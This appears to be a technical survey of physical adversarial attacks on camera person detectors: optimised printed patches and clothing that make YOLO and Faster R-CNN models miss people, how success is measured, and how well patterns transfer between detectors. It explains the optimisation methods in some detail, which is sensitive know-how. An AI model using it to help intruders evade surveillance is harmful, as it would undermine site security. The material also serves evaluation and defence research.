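# Adversarial Evasion of Person and Vehicle Detectors in Security Surveillance

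## What does a camera detector do, and what counts as evading it?

Adversarial evasion of a camera detector means changing how a person or a vehicle looks so that the neural network analysing the video fails to report it. The person may be in plain view. Researchers have caused this failure with printed patterns, clothing, heat sources and odd postures. Such failures matter for site security because a few operators cannot watch hundreds of cameras, and software increasingly chooses which pictures they look at.

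The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) divides automated surveillance into detecting people, identifying them, tracking them and recognising their actions. It found that only attacks on detection had been researched thoroughly. A second survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026), sorts each attack by how long its effect lasts, which sensors it fools, what object carries it and what goes wrong for the operator. This section starts with detection because identification, tracking and action recognition all work on the detector's output.

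### One frame, from lens to screen

A security camera might cover a strip of ground inside a fence and deliver several pictures a second. Software resizes each picture to the network's input size, which was 640 by 640 pixels for the detectors tested in *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026). A distant person may cover few of those pixels. The network turns the pixels into a long list of candidate boxes. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes each candidate as having coordinates, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a score for every class of object, such as "person" or "truck". The box's confidence is the objectness score multiplied by the class score.

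The software then discards every box whose confidence is below the confidence threshold, a system setting between 0 and 1 that is not part of the network. Most evasion exploits this step. The network has usually still produced a box around the hidden person, but the evasion has lowered the box's confidence below the threshold.

The next step is to remove duplicates, because a network often puts many slightly different boxes around one person. The standard method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the box with the highest score and deletes others that overlap it heavily. Overlap is measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0. A box around exactly the top half of a person has an IoU of 0.5 with a box around the whole person, which is the usual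 threshold for counting a detection as correct in tests.

A tracker joins the surviving boxes from frame to frame into a path for each person, and the system then applies an alarm rule to these paths. The Home Office's *i-LIDS user guide*, written for a British government test of video analytics, gives the example of raising an alarm when a vehicle has stood in a defined zone for more than 60 seconds. If the rule fires, a clip appears on an operator's screen, and the operator decides what caused the alarm, a step security staff call assessment.

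### Three ways to get from pixels to boxes

Two-stage detectors, of which Faster R-CNN is the best known, first propose regions that might contain an object, then classify each region and adjust its box. One-stage detectors skip the proposals and predict boxes and classes for positions all over the picture in a single pass, which makes them fast enough for live video. The YOLO models, a long series by several teams, are one-stage detectors. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the YOLO family the most widely deployed real-time detector in industry. Their claim may be biased because they make the product, but it would help to explain why so many attack papers target YOLO models.

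Transformer detectors, which began with DETR, work from a fixed set of "queries". Each query uses information from the image to predict either one object or nothing. Training pairs every real object with exactly one query, so the model doesn't need a separate step to remove duplicates. This used to clearly distinguish transformer detectors from other detectors, but YOLO26, a one-stage model, also works without duplicate removal.

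The differences between detector families matter because a hostile pattern works by lowering a number inside the detector, and that number is in different places in different families. In *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) needed one objective to lower the highest "person" score in the one-stage YOLOv2 and another to push every region proposed by Faster R-CNN towards the class "background". The next section explains how to compute such patterns.

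But a detector's family predicts its vulnerability less well than one might expect. Liang and colleagues computed a separate adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make a detector fail, against each of their models. The patches defeated a small YOLO11 model on 78.3% of test images, a small YOLO26 on 65.3% and the transformer RT-DETRv2 on 61.9%. The YOLO26 model's rate was therefore closer to the transformer's than to the other YOLO model's.

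### What the percentages measure

Papers in this field report two main measures. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images, or of people in them, for which the detector fails. Average precision (AP) scores the detector's accuracy across all thresholds from 0 to 100, and a successful attack lowers it. The two measures can lead to very different conclusions about the same attack, as a made-up test with four people and one coat on a hook will show. The numbers in the example are the detector's confidence in the box around each person and around the coat.

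| | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Coat (false box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Patterned clothes | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector finds all four people when they wear ordinary clothes but only Ann when they wear patterned ones, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 75%. At a threshold of 0.25, it misses only Dee in patterned clothes, so the ASR is 25%.

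AP is calculated by going down the list of boxes from the highest score. Each step gives a precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and a recall (the share of people found so far), and AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall. In ordinary clothes, all four people rank above the coat, and AP is 100. In patterned clothes, the coat outranks Dee, so precision is 4/5 when the list reaches her, and AP is 25 + 25 + 25 + 25 × 0.8 = 95. AP has fallen by only five points, although three of the four people no longer appear on the operator's screen. Because AP depends on the order of the boxes, it hardly changes when every person's score drops, as long as the false boxes still score lower.

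AP can also overstate evasion. Cao and colleagues show pictures in which a patch breaks one good box into several partial ones, so AP drops to nearly zero even though no person goes completely undetected. Papers also calculate AP differently. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) averages it over overlap requirements from 0.5 to 0.95, a much stricter test than 0.5 alone.

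ASR has more versions than AP, and equally valid versions can give different figures for the same footage. Suppose that two people in patterned clothes walk through ten frames, and that the detector misses both of them in two frames, one of them in four, and neither in the remaining four. The detector missed 8 of 20 appearances, so ASR is 40% if each appearance of a person counts separately. It is 60% if it counts the frames in which the detector missed at least one person, and 20% if it counts only the frames in which the detector missed both.

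Published definitions of evasion differ in what they count and in the confidence threshold they use. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) divides the number of undetected people by the number of annotated people, with a threshold of 0.7. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts images, with a threshold of 0.5. Xu and colleagues counted video frames, with a threshold of 0.7, and in their digital tests a frame counted as a success only if the detector also found the normally dressed person in it.

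The overlap rule can change the result as much as the counting method does. Cao and colleagues scored one existing patch twice on the same images and detector. The attack success rate (ASR) was 52.28% under the usual rule, which counts any box with an IoU below 0.5 as a miss, and 36.16% under their own rule, which requires that no box touch the person at all. For some other pairs of models, their measure gives the higher rate (35.34% against 30.32% in one case), because it also counts a whole image as a success when a single person in it disappears.

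Whether a badly placed box should count as a failure depends on what the box is for. Cao and colleagues are concerned with cars, which will brake even if the box covers only half of a pedestrian. Liang and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that a confident box in the wrong place is worse than no box because later parts of the system cannot detect the error. For a simple intrusion alarm, Cao and colleagues seem closer to the truth, since a sloppy box marked "person" inside the zone still sets it off. Placement matters more if the system steers a second camera onto the box. The distinction makes a large difference in practice. On street scenes, Liang and colleagues' patch defeated the detector GDINO-Base on 40.2% of images, but the model returned no box in only 1.4%.

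Evasion success also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. With the patch and images held fixed, Liang and colleagues measured 67.2% success against the small YOLO11 at a threshold of 0.1 and 83.8% at 0.7. Against GDINO-Base, which looks for whatever object the user types in, success rose from 3.6% at 0.1 to 77.4% at 0.4. A site that runs its detector at 0.3 therefore cannot judge its exposure from a paper that tested at 0.7. Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder but causes more nuisance alarms.

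Finally, evasion results can mislead when they lack a baseline. Detectors miss some people in ordinary clothes, and they miss more when people wear loud garments or hold a large square over the chest. In the digital tests of the thermal-image study, ordinary clothing produced an ASR of 4.65%, a random pattern 38.19% and the optimised pattern 86.38%. Without the random-pattern figure, a reader would credit the optimisation with far too much of the effect. *AdvScene* (2026) reports an "attack gain", the extra failures that the patch adds to those a difficult view would have caused anyway. Liang and colleagues put a plain grey square where the patch would go and score the patch only on images in which the detector still finds its target.

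These corrections can give different results. In the table above, at a threshold of 0.7, the detector misses Dee even in ordinary clothes, so the baseline miss rate is 25%. Subtracting that from the raw 100% leaves 75%, but counting only the three people the detector finds in ordinary clothes gives 100%.

### From a missed box to an unnoticed intruder

Everything so far concerns a missed box in one frame. Three more things have to happen before an intruder can walk in unseen, which is what people outside the field tend to imagine when they hear "evaded the detector."

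Missed detections can make a tracker lose a person's path. Trackers commonly bridge a gap of a few frames, so scattered misses may change nothing. A longer gap can end the path, and the same person then reappears under a new identity. Attacks on tracking therefore need their own metrics, and *PapMOT* (2025) proposes several that count identity switches as well as detection errors.

Next, the alarm has to stay silent, which depends on the alarm rule as much as on the detector. Xu and colleagues' printed T-shirt defeated YOLOv2 in 57% of frames from a real camera. Suppose the wearer is in view for 50 frames and each frame is independent. If one detection is enough to raise the alarm, the chance of crossing without an alarm is 0.57 to the power of 50, which is less than one in a trillion. If the rule requires detections in ten consecutive frames, the alarm sounds in roughly one crossing out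 of 200. Real frames are not independent (someone facing the camera will probably still face it a tenth of a second later, so misses come in runs), and few real rules are as crude as these two. But the attack success rate is 57% in both cases, so it can't show by itself whether the alarm will sound.

If the detector raises no alarm, an operator who happens to be watching the screen may still notice the intruder, or another kind of sensor may trip. Conversely, the alarm may sound and a tired operator may assume it was a fox.

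Most research measures only whether the detector fails to draw a box around a person or vehicle. Nguyen and colleagues found that the main measure in the work they reviewed was the change in the detector's precision. Dela Cruz and colleagues argue that per-frame results alone cannot establish whether a surveillance system is robust. Even *AdvSerial* (2026), which used cameras mounted three and five metres up to imitate surveillance, scores individual detections.

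Some tests have evaluated systems by their alarms. The i-LIDS benchmark, for example, required a system to report defined events in realistic CCTV footage with few false alarms. Its scenarios included a "sterile zone", according to the British government page *Imagery Library for Intelligent Detection Systems*. Distribution of the footage ended in November 2014, years before the first adversarial T-shirt. According to BRE's *CPNI Video Analytics Scheme*, the programme has since shut down, and a consultation on a replacement was to run until April 2025.

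### What the attacker knows

An ASR also depends on how much the attacker knew. In its taxonomy, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists the attacker's knowledge, goals and capabilities among the main ways to classify attacks.

A white-box attacker has the target model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to a pattern would move the score. All of Liang and colleagues' figures are white-box results, as is the 57% for the T-shirt, which Xu and colleagues designed against the same detector they tested it on. White-box results give engineers a sensible worst case, but they are a poor forecast of what an outsider without access to the model could do.

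A black-box attacker lacks that access. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) describes one who sends the model inputs and builds an imitation from its outputs. Cao and colleagues point out that this takes extensive access and easily raises alarms. The alternative, called transfer, is to compute a pattern against another model and rely on it to work on the target too. Guesmi and colleagues call that "grey-box" and Cao and colleagues call it "black-box", so readers can't tell from the label in an abstract what the attacker had to work with.

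An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence in place. A filter that stops every known pattern may have been tested only against patterns designed without knowledge of it, so *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tests defences against adaptive attacks separately. An attacker can know the detector without knowing the defence, or the reverse.

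## How can a printed pattern hide a person from a detector?

An attacker who has a copy of a detector can use it to design a pattern that defeats it. Software pastes a square of random colours onto the people in a large set of photographs, runs the detector and records its confidence score for each person. With white-box access, the software can also calculate whether slightly changing the colour of each pixel in the square would raise or lower those scores. It shifts every pixel's colour slightly in the direction that lowers the scores, then repeats the process with the new square on more photographs.

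Engineers train detectors in nearly the same way, except that here the square changes while the network stays fixed. The result is a single pattern that also lowers the detector's scores for people who were not in the photographs, so it needs no further computing once printed on paper or cloth.

### What the software minimises

Almost every study in this section minimises some version of this sum:

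E[ S( R(x, P, t) ) ] + λ · V(P)

P is the pattern, x is a photograph of a person, and t is a random set of viewing conditions, such as a tilt or a change of light. R(x, P, t) is the picture after pasting P onto the person in x under those conditions, and S is the detector's score for that person. E is the average over many photographs and conditions. V measures how rough the pattern is, and λ sets how much weight smoothness gets relative to hiding the person.

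If S is the score for the class "person", lowering it can simply make the detector label the person as something else. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019), when S included the class score, one pattern came to look like a teddy bear, and the detector scored "teddy bear" above "person". Lowering the objectness score instead worked better. In simulation, YOLOv2 still found 26% of the people it had found before, compared with 78% when the software lowered only the class score and 87% when the square held random noise. A person labelled "teddy bear" will still trigger an alarm that reacts to any object, but not one that reacts only to "person".

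In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) add up the scores of all the candidate boxes in the picture, but leave out any box once its score is well below the cut-off. The optimisation therefore works only on boxes that might still count as detections.

The average matters because a pattern can work well in one picture and fail in the next. Suppose that pattern A gives a person a score of 0.05 when seen straight on, 0.80 when tilted and 0.95 in shade, while pattern B gives 0.30, 0.35 and 0.40. Software that tested only the straight-on view would choose A. The average score is 0.60 for A and 0.35 for B, so software that tested all three views would choose B, which stays under a confidence threshold of 0.5 in every view.

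*Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced expectation over transformations, the method of averaging over viewing conditions. Earlier adversarial pictures had fooled image classifiers on a screen but stopped working when the angle or viewpoint changed. The new method drew random changes at every step of the optimisation and lowered the average score across them. Thys and colleagues varied their pattern's rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and added noise. The method prepares a pattern only for the changes its designers included, so much of the later work adds more realistic ones.

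The smoothness term V adds up the colour differences between neighbouring pixels, so fine speckle scores high and broad patches of colour score low. Thys and colleagues used it to prevent noisy patterns. Wu and colleagues used it because software skips some pixels when it shrinks a pattern to fit a small figure in a photograph, and those pixels would otherwise hardly ever change during the optimisation. The term ties them to their neighbours.

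Printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show. Thys and colleagues therefore added a third term, which penalises each pixel for its distance from the nearest printable colour. Xu and colleagues found that term hard to balance against the others, so they replaced it with a model of how screen colours come out on cloth and made this one of the transformations. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (Zhou, Chan and colleagues, 2025) allowed only printable colours from the start.

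### Why a small square can hide a whole body

It is surprising that a printed square over the chest can hide a person, because the head, arms and legs stay in view and the pattern has to suppress many candidate boxes. YOLOv2 divides the picture into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions in each, so a picture of 416 by 416 pixels produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 boxes. Many of them overlap any one person. Wu and colleagues point out that suppressing one of these boxes doesn't hide the person, because the step that removes duplicates will keep another. The pattern has to push the scores of all the overlapping boxes below the detection threshold at once.

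A printed pattern can hide a person because the detector bases each prediction on an area of the picture much larger than that prediction's own grid cell. A pattern in the middle of the body can therefore affect nearly every box that could represent the person. Wu and colleagues mapped YOLOv2's scores across whole pictures and found that the scores dropped where people carried the pattern.

A simplified calculation shows how one region can outweigh the rest. In this example, a detector adds up positive numbers for evidence of a person and negative numbers for evidence against, then converts the total into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the standard logistic function. The total starts at −2 because most places in a picture contain nobody. The head adds 2, the legs 1.5 and the torso 1.5, which brings the total to 3 and the confidence to 0.95. A grey square over the torso removes that part's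 contribution, so the total falls to 1.5 and the confidence to 0.82, which is still an easy detection. An optimised pattern in the same place can also add evidence against a person. If it contributes −4, the total is −2.5 and the confidence 0.08, even though the head and legs are unchanged.

Real networks are less simple than this, but Wu and colleagues' control experiments are consistent with the explanation. In simulation, YOLOv2's average precision (AP) for people was 63.6 without any patch. A grey patch reduced it to 48.0, and a pattern optimised against the same detector reduced it to 10.7. Covering part of the body therefore lowered AP by about 16 points, and optimising the pattern lowered it by another 37. A crop of Georges Seurat's painting *A Sunday Afternoon on the Island of La Grande Jatte*, which looks rather like the optimised pattern to a human eye, reduced AP only to 43.4.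 On printed posters, the optimised pattern worked poorly when held upside down. Its effect therefore depends on the details of the pattern, not just on having a busy or colourful surface.

Researchers know less about what those details do inside the network. *DOEPatch* (2023) notes that no comprehensive explanation exists and suggests that patterns lower the "person" score partly by strengthening other categories, which would fit the teddy bear. *Eigenpatches* (2023) says that patches alter the detector's activations for the class under attack. It looks for components shared by many patches made to attack the YOLOv7 detector, which might help to harden detectors.

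Many researchers used to believe that image classifiers recognise things mainly by surface texture, which would let a strong artificial texture easily drown out a person. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) suppressed texture, shape and colour separately and found that standard classifiers relied mostly on local shape, meaning small pieces of outline and structure. This result may not carry over fully to detectors, because it comes from classifiers, which name the content of a picture. The paper also acknowledges that its methods weaken a feature without removing it.

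*AdvSerial* applies the local-shape finding to person detectors and argues that the most stable patterns break up the shapes by which a network recognises a person. Its evidence is indirect. In simulation, its pattern had an 89.7% success rate against YOLOv2 whether a correct box had to overlap the person by 0.1 or by 0.5, which suggests that boxes disappeared instead of moving. This shows that scores fell, but not which features were responsible. When Wu and colleagues pasted a pattern computed to hide people onto television sets, AP for televisions dropped from 75.4 to 12.4, while a grey patch lowered it only to 61.8. At least some patterns therefore seem to suppress objects in general, which is hard to reconcile with an explanation specific to people.

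Zhou and colleagues suggest that detectors depend heavily on the head, because leaving the hat out of their outfit of shirt, trousers and hat cut the success rate of the real garments from 86.2% to 61.7% of frames. That may be right, but their simulated cameras looked down at 40 to 70 degrees, and from there a hat takes up a good part of the visible person. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the drop was due to the importance of the head and how much to the loss of patterned area.

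### From a board to clothing

Thys and colleagues designed their pattern for a small board that a person holds in front of the body. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had targeted stop signs, which all look alike, whereas people differ in build, dress and posture. The researchers measured the 26% recall by pasting the pattern into photographs. They also filmed people holding a printed copy. The detector missed the people in the film, but the researchers did not measure a success rate for the printed copy. The board's position seemed to matter, probably because the software had always pasted the pattern at the same place on the body.

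It is harder to fool a detector with a pattern on cloth, because cloth folds. Xu and colleagues recomputed the Thys pattern on their own footage, printed it on a T-shirt and filmed people walking in it, but it defeated YOLOv2 in only 18% of frames. Their own shirt differed mainly in that the transformations used to compute its pattern included wrinkles, based on film of real shirts in motion. It averaged 57%, with 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in places and on people not in the training footage. A version computed without wrinkles reached 37%.

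Wu and colleagues also simulated crumpled fabric, but doing so made their patterns less effective, even in purely digital tests. They attribute this to the added difficulty of the optimisation. Another possible reason is that their distortions were random, while Xu and colleagues had copied the movement of real shirts. Optimising a pattern for folds that cloth never makes could waste much of its capacity.

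Wu and colleagues mainly aimed to measure attacks systematically. They used 630 photographs to test printed posters, including controls without a poster, and 360 to test printed clothing. They counted an attack as a full success only if the detector drew no box for the person, and as a partial success if the box covered less than half of the person. Their best sweatshirts fully succeeded against YOLOv2 about half the time. To find out why printed patterns did worse than digital ones, they dressed printed photographs of people in small paper patterns and photographed these "paper dolls". Although the dolls involved no cloth, the patterns worked only slightly better on them than on the posters. Wu and colleagues concluded that the camera's pixelation, processing and compression probably caused most of the loss in effectiveness.

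### Patterns that work from every side

A pattern on the chest is hidden when the wearer faces away from the camera, and only a distorted strip of it is visible from the side. Repeating the pattern across the garment does not fully solve this, because the camera then captures pieces of several copies and perhaps no complete one.

In *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) cut random pieces from patterns and pasted them onto people in photographs. The complete Thys pattern lowered YOLOv2's AP from 100 to 35.2, but random pieces of a sheet covered with copies of that pattern lowered it only to 82.7. To make the pieces more effective, they optimised a repeating texture by taking a random section at each step and adjusting it to lower the detector's score. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 36.2, close to the result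 for the complete Thys pattern.

Three people wore clothes made with the adversarial texture and turned in a circle while a camera filmed them from two metres away. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, was 89% for a dress, 77% for a T-shirt and 29% for a skirt, compared with 9% for random colours. The clothes worked least well from the side, where the least fabric was visible.

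The following year, a team with the same lead author published a different approach and found a flaw in the earlier one. Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, tested the 2022 texture against Faster R-CNN in simulation. The texture succeeded in 99.98% of cases at the usual overlap requirement of 0.5, but in only 21.7% at 0.1 and 1.4% at 0.01. The detector had often drawn a box that contained the person but was much too large, which most intrusion alarms would treat as a detection. The flaw may be limited to certain detectors, because when Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison on YOLOv3, the same texture's success rate fell only from 82.3% to 76.9%.

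The 2023 method optimises a clothing pattern on a three-dimensional model of a person. Software renders the clothed figure from many sides against photographs of real places, and it can trace a change in the detector's score back through each picture to the point on the cloth that caused it. The software also bends and stretches the virtual clothing, because real clothes never hang exactly like the model. The pattern had to look like ordinary camouflage, which matters more for human observers than for detectors.

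The stretching was essential. Against Faster R-CNN, real clothes made with the full method reached an attack success rate of 85.9%. Clothes made without the stretching reached 19.3%, and random camouflage never hid its wearer. This supports Xu and colleagues in the disagreement about wrinkles, at least when the simulated cloth behaves somewhat like real cloth.

### Whole videos, and the newest garments

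All these methods minimise an average over separate pictures. That average can be very low even if the detector easily finds the person in one frame out of fifty, which may be enough to raise an alarm. Zhou and colleagues therefore optimised their outfit over complete simulated walks, using a physical model of moving cloth, and gave the most weight to the frames in which the detector was most confident.

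They also reported how often the detector failed for an entire video, which is closer to what a guard force needs to know. In simulation, the outfit evaded YOLOv3 in 94.7% of frames, and 73.6% of videos contained no detection. The real garments evaded it in 86.2% of frames, and 39.6% of videos contained no detection. An alarm that needs only one detection would therefore have sounded in about 60% of the real clips. If misses were independent from frame to frame, far fewer than 39.6% of videos would have had no detection. Misses come in long runs, so multiplying per-frame miss rates can make a site look much safer than it is.

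The weighting by frame explains much of this. Without it, the real garments still defeated the detector in 71.3% of frames, but in only 4.2% of complete videos. Reporting only the per-frame figure would have hidden most of the difference between the two outfits.

*AdvSerial*, published in July 2026, also optimises over consecutive frames, for cameras mounted above head height. Its real garments had an attack success rate of 74.8% against YOLOv5 and lowered the detector's mean confidence from 84.3% to 39.4%. A site with a confidence threshold as low as 30% would probably still keep a fair number of these detections, because the mean is above that threshold.

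The most recent design, from *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, August 2026), builds a camouflage texture from small tiles and optimises both the tiles and their arrangement on a realistic virtual person, in varied weather and light. The paper reports an average ASR of 86.2% across detectors. Zhou and colleagues report the same figure for real garments, but the *AdvTiles* figure is almost certainly a simulated result, because the tests on multiple detectors that the paper describes are digital. Wang and colleagues also made real clothing, which succeeded more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, but they give no overall average for it.

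The table separates simulated results from real ones. Each row uses the study's own measure, which is ASR unless otherwise noted.

| Study | Pattern carrier | Detector | Simulated | Real object on camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues, 2019 | Hand-held board | YOLOv2 | 74% of detections lost | Film only, no rate |
| Xu and colleagues, 2019 | T-shirt | YOLOv2 | 74% | 57% |
| Wu and colleagues, 2019 | Sweatshirt | YOLOv2 | AP from 63.6 to 10.7 | About 50% |
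| Hu and colleagues, 2022 | Dress | YOLOv2 | AP from 100 to 36.2 | 89%, mean over thresholds |
| Hu and colleagues, 2023 | T-shirt and trousers | Faster R-CNN | 99.4% | 85.9% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2025 | Shirt, trousers and hat | YOLOv3 | 94.7% | 86.2% |
| *AdvSerial*, 2026 | Patterned garments | YOLOv5 | 89.9% | 74.8% |
| Wang and colleagues, 2026 | T-shirt and trousers | YOLOv5 | 97.5% | Above 90% at most angles |

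The same pattern can score very differently from one paper to the next, so the columns, read downwards, are not a record of steady progress. The 2023 camouflage had a simulated ASR of 94.5% against YOLOv3 in its designers' tests but only about 41% in Zhou and colleagues' tests on the same detector. The likely reason is that Zhou and colleagues used camera views from well above, while the original tests used views near eye level. Papers usually compare a new method with its rivals under the conditions the new method was designed for, so the size of its lead is hard to trust.

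Some of the improvement since 2019 also comes from covering more of the body. In Wang and colleagues' simulation against YOLOv5, the Thys pattern did no better as a single patch than random camouflage (12.6% against 12.8%), but it reached 62.1% when repeated over all the clothing. The same change raised the 2022 texture from 39.1% to 96.9%, close to the new design's 97.5%.

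## Does a pattern made against one detector work on another?

Researchers usually test a pattern first on the detector they designed it against. An intruder would seldom know which model a site runs, and the vendor may have retrained it, so the pattern would usually have to transfer to a detector that was not used to design it. Published results range from almost no transfer to almost complete transfer. Much of this disagreement comes from how researchers set up their tests.

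### Why patterns transfer, and why they stop

Detectors with different designs often learn from the same pictures. Many public models are pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. Two networks trained to recognise people on the same photographs probably rely on some of the same visual features, so a pattern that disrupts those features in one may disrupt them in the other. *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (Bayer, Münch and colleagues, 2024) cites a supporting experiment, in which attacks transferred better between detectors whose training data overlapped more.

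A patch may also transfer better between detectors that process images in similar ways. *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* tested patches on 21 ordinary YOLO models. Under one of its training schemes, patches tended to be less effective against these models if the detector they were designed against had been hardened (retrained to resist patches) more times. The paper suggests that less hardened detectors have internal activations closer to those of ordinary models.

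A pattern can fail to transfer because the second detector works differently from the one it was made against. A pattern that lowers the objectness score in a one-stage detector may leave the region proposals of a two-stage detector largely intact. Input size could matter too, because a pattern that spans 60 pixels in a 640-pixel image spans only 39 when the image is resized to 416 pixels, and its finest details may disappear.

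Retraining a detector on a site's own footage should weaken transfer further, because the detector then shares less training data with any public model. Bayer and colleagues used the public COCO versions of all their detectors, so their results cannot confirm this prediction or show how much protection retraining gives.

### 280 patches against 28 detectors

Bayer and colleagues tested how well patches transfer between real-time detectors. They computed 280 patches, ten against each of 28 models, and tried each patch on all 28. The models were YOLO versions, apart from a few RT-DETR transformers. The researchers designed the patches on INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs, and tested them on other INRIA photographs and on COCO. They digitally pasted each patch onto the middle of every person, with the patch's sides three-quarters as long as the shorter side of the person's box. They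 measured the fall in mean average precision (mAP), which is AP averaged over object classes, overlap requirements or both.

Patches designed against a larger model usually transferred better than patches designed against a smaller model of the same family. Patches designed against the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models transferred best, and those models were also the most resistant to patches designed against other families. That resistance is little evidence of how well they would withstand a patch designed against them.

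Patches designed against RT-DETR, YOLO-NAS and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred worst. Patches from nearly every other family hurt YOLO-NAS more than its own patches did, and the result for RT-DETR was much the same. The patches were therefore weak even on the models they were designed for, which suggests that the optimisation had worked badly. Their poor transfer is not good evidence that transformers and YOLO models are too different for a pattern to work on both.

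*AdvSerial* gives another reason to doubt that conclusion, because its patterns transferred better in one direction than in the other. The pattern designed against the transformer D-DETR succeeded about 74% of the time on YOLO models, while the patterns designed against YOLO models succeeded 16% to 62% of the time on D-DETR.

### Results that seem to conflict

In *DePatch* (2024), Cheng, Zhang and colleagues retested the repeating clothing texture that Hu and colleagues designed against YOLOv2 in 2022. They counted each detector's own confident boxes on unaltered pictures as correct, so AP started at about 100. The texture lowered AP to 36.5 on YOLOv2, but only to 75.5 on Faster R-CNN, 88.0 on YOLOv3 and 90.7 on YOLOv5. Cheng and colleagues concluded that the texture lost nearly all its effect on other detectors, which is a fair description of the results for the two newer YOLO models but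 less so for Faster R-CNN.

Cheng and colleagues' method erases random blocks of the patch during optimisation, so that each part becomes effective without the others. A patch made this way against YOLOv2 lowered AP to 20.1 on YOLOv2, 32.1 on YOLOv3 and 60.4 on YOLOv5. They say their patches transfer very well within the YOLO series or within the R-CNN series. They suggest that transfer between the two series is harder because R-CNN models produce many more candidate boxes, each of which is another chance to detect the person.

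Their figures only partly fit that account. The patch designed against YOLOv2 did more damage to Faster R-CNN (AP 55.0) than to YOLOv5. A patch designed against Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's AP to 25.7, further than the YOLOv2 patch did. Whether two detectors belong to the same family seems a rather poor guide to whether a particular patch will transfer between them.

Cheng and colleagues also filmed three people wearing patterned posters and clothes. Their method succeeded in 80% of frames with posters and 91% with clothes, averaged over the test conditions. However, they tested the patterns on YOLOv2, the detector they had designed them against, so these trials don't measure transfer. The researchers also counted a badly placed box as a success, and they acknowledge that their patch sometimes leaves a "person" box in the wrong position.

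Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, report much stronger transfer. Their patch, TriPatch, attacks confidence scores, box positions and duplicate removal together. They designed a version against each of seven YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, then tested each version on all eight. The target's mAP fell from an assumed 100 to 45 or below in every case.

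For some of these results, it is unclear which detector the patch was designed against and which it was tested on, because the paper's text and table are inconsistent. According to the text, a patch designed against YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 44.3 on INRIA, and a patch designed against Faster R-CNN left YOLOv2 with 1.2. The table's labels swap the two detectors' roles. The text is probably right, because its reading makes the old YOLOv2 the easiest target for every patch on INRIA, though not on COCO. The paper also describes its attacks as generally stronger on INRIA than on COCO, but its table shows a lower mAP on COCO for every patch tested on the detector it was designed against.

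TriPatch does not name the detector used in its physical trials, so they cannot show whether the patch transferred. Volunteers wore a printed square 24 centimetres wide at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it or turned 30 degrees to either side. Yan and colleagues report high success rates over 20 trials at each combination of distance and angle. They call 1.5 metres a typical far range for surveillance, which is hard to accept for a camera watching a perimeter. On the wide-angle security camera used for *AdvSerial*, such a square would span about 160 pixels at 1.5 metres but only 8 at 30 metres.

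*AdvSerial* found that patterns transferred well between some YOLO models but poorly from YOLO to Faster R-CNN. A pattern designed against YOLOv5 succeeded on 87% of images against YOLOv2, but the paper's YOLO patterns succeeded on only 3.8% to 29.9% against Faster R-CNN. Plain white, plain grey and random patches succeeded on about 6% against Faster R-CNN, so the 3.8% result shows no transfer. Another table in the paper gives a 79.2% success rate for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with the lower range.

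The paper also tested seven older patterns, all designed against YOLOv2, on small versions of YOLOv8, YOLOv10 and YOLOv12. With six of the seven, the newer detectors still found at least 92% of people. With *AdvSerial*'s own YOLOv2 pattern, YOLOv8 found 64% of people, YOLOv10 found 67% and YOLOv12 found 92%.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) makes the most careful comparison with random patterns. A Voronoi diagram divides a surface into cells around a set of points. In this study, each cell has a colour from a fixed camouflage palette, and the software moves the points to lower the detector's scores but cannot change the colours. The researchers designed the patterns against one version of YOLOv10 and applied them to the clothes of computer-rendered people. They compared these with random patterns that had the same colours and number of cells.

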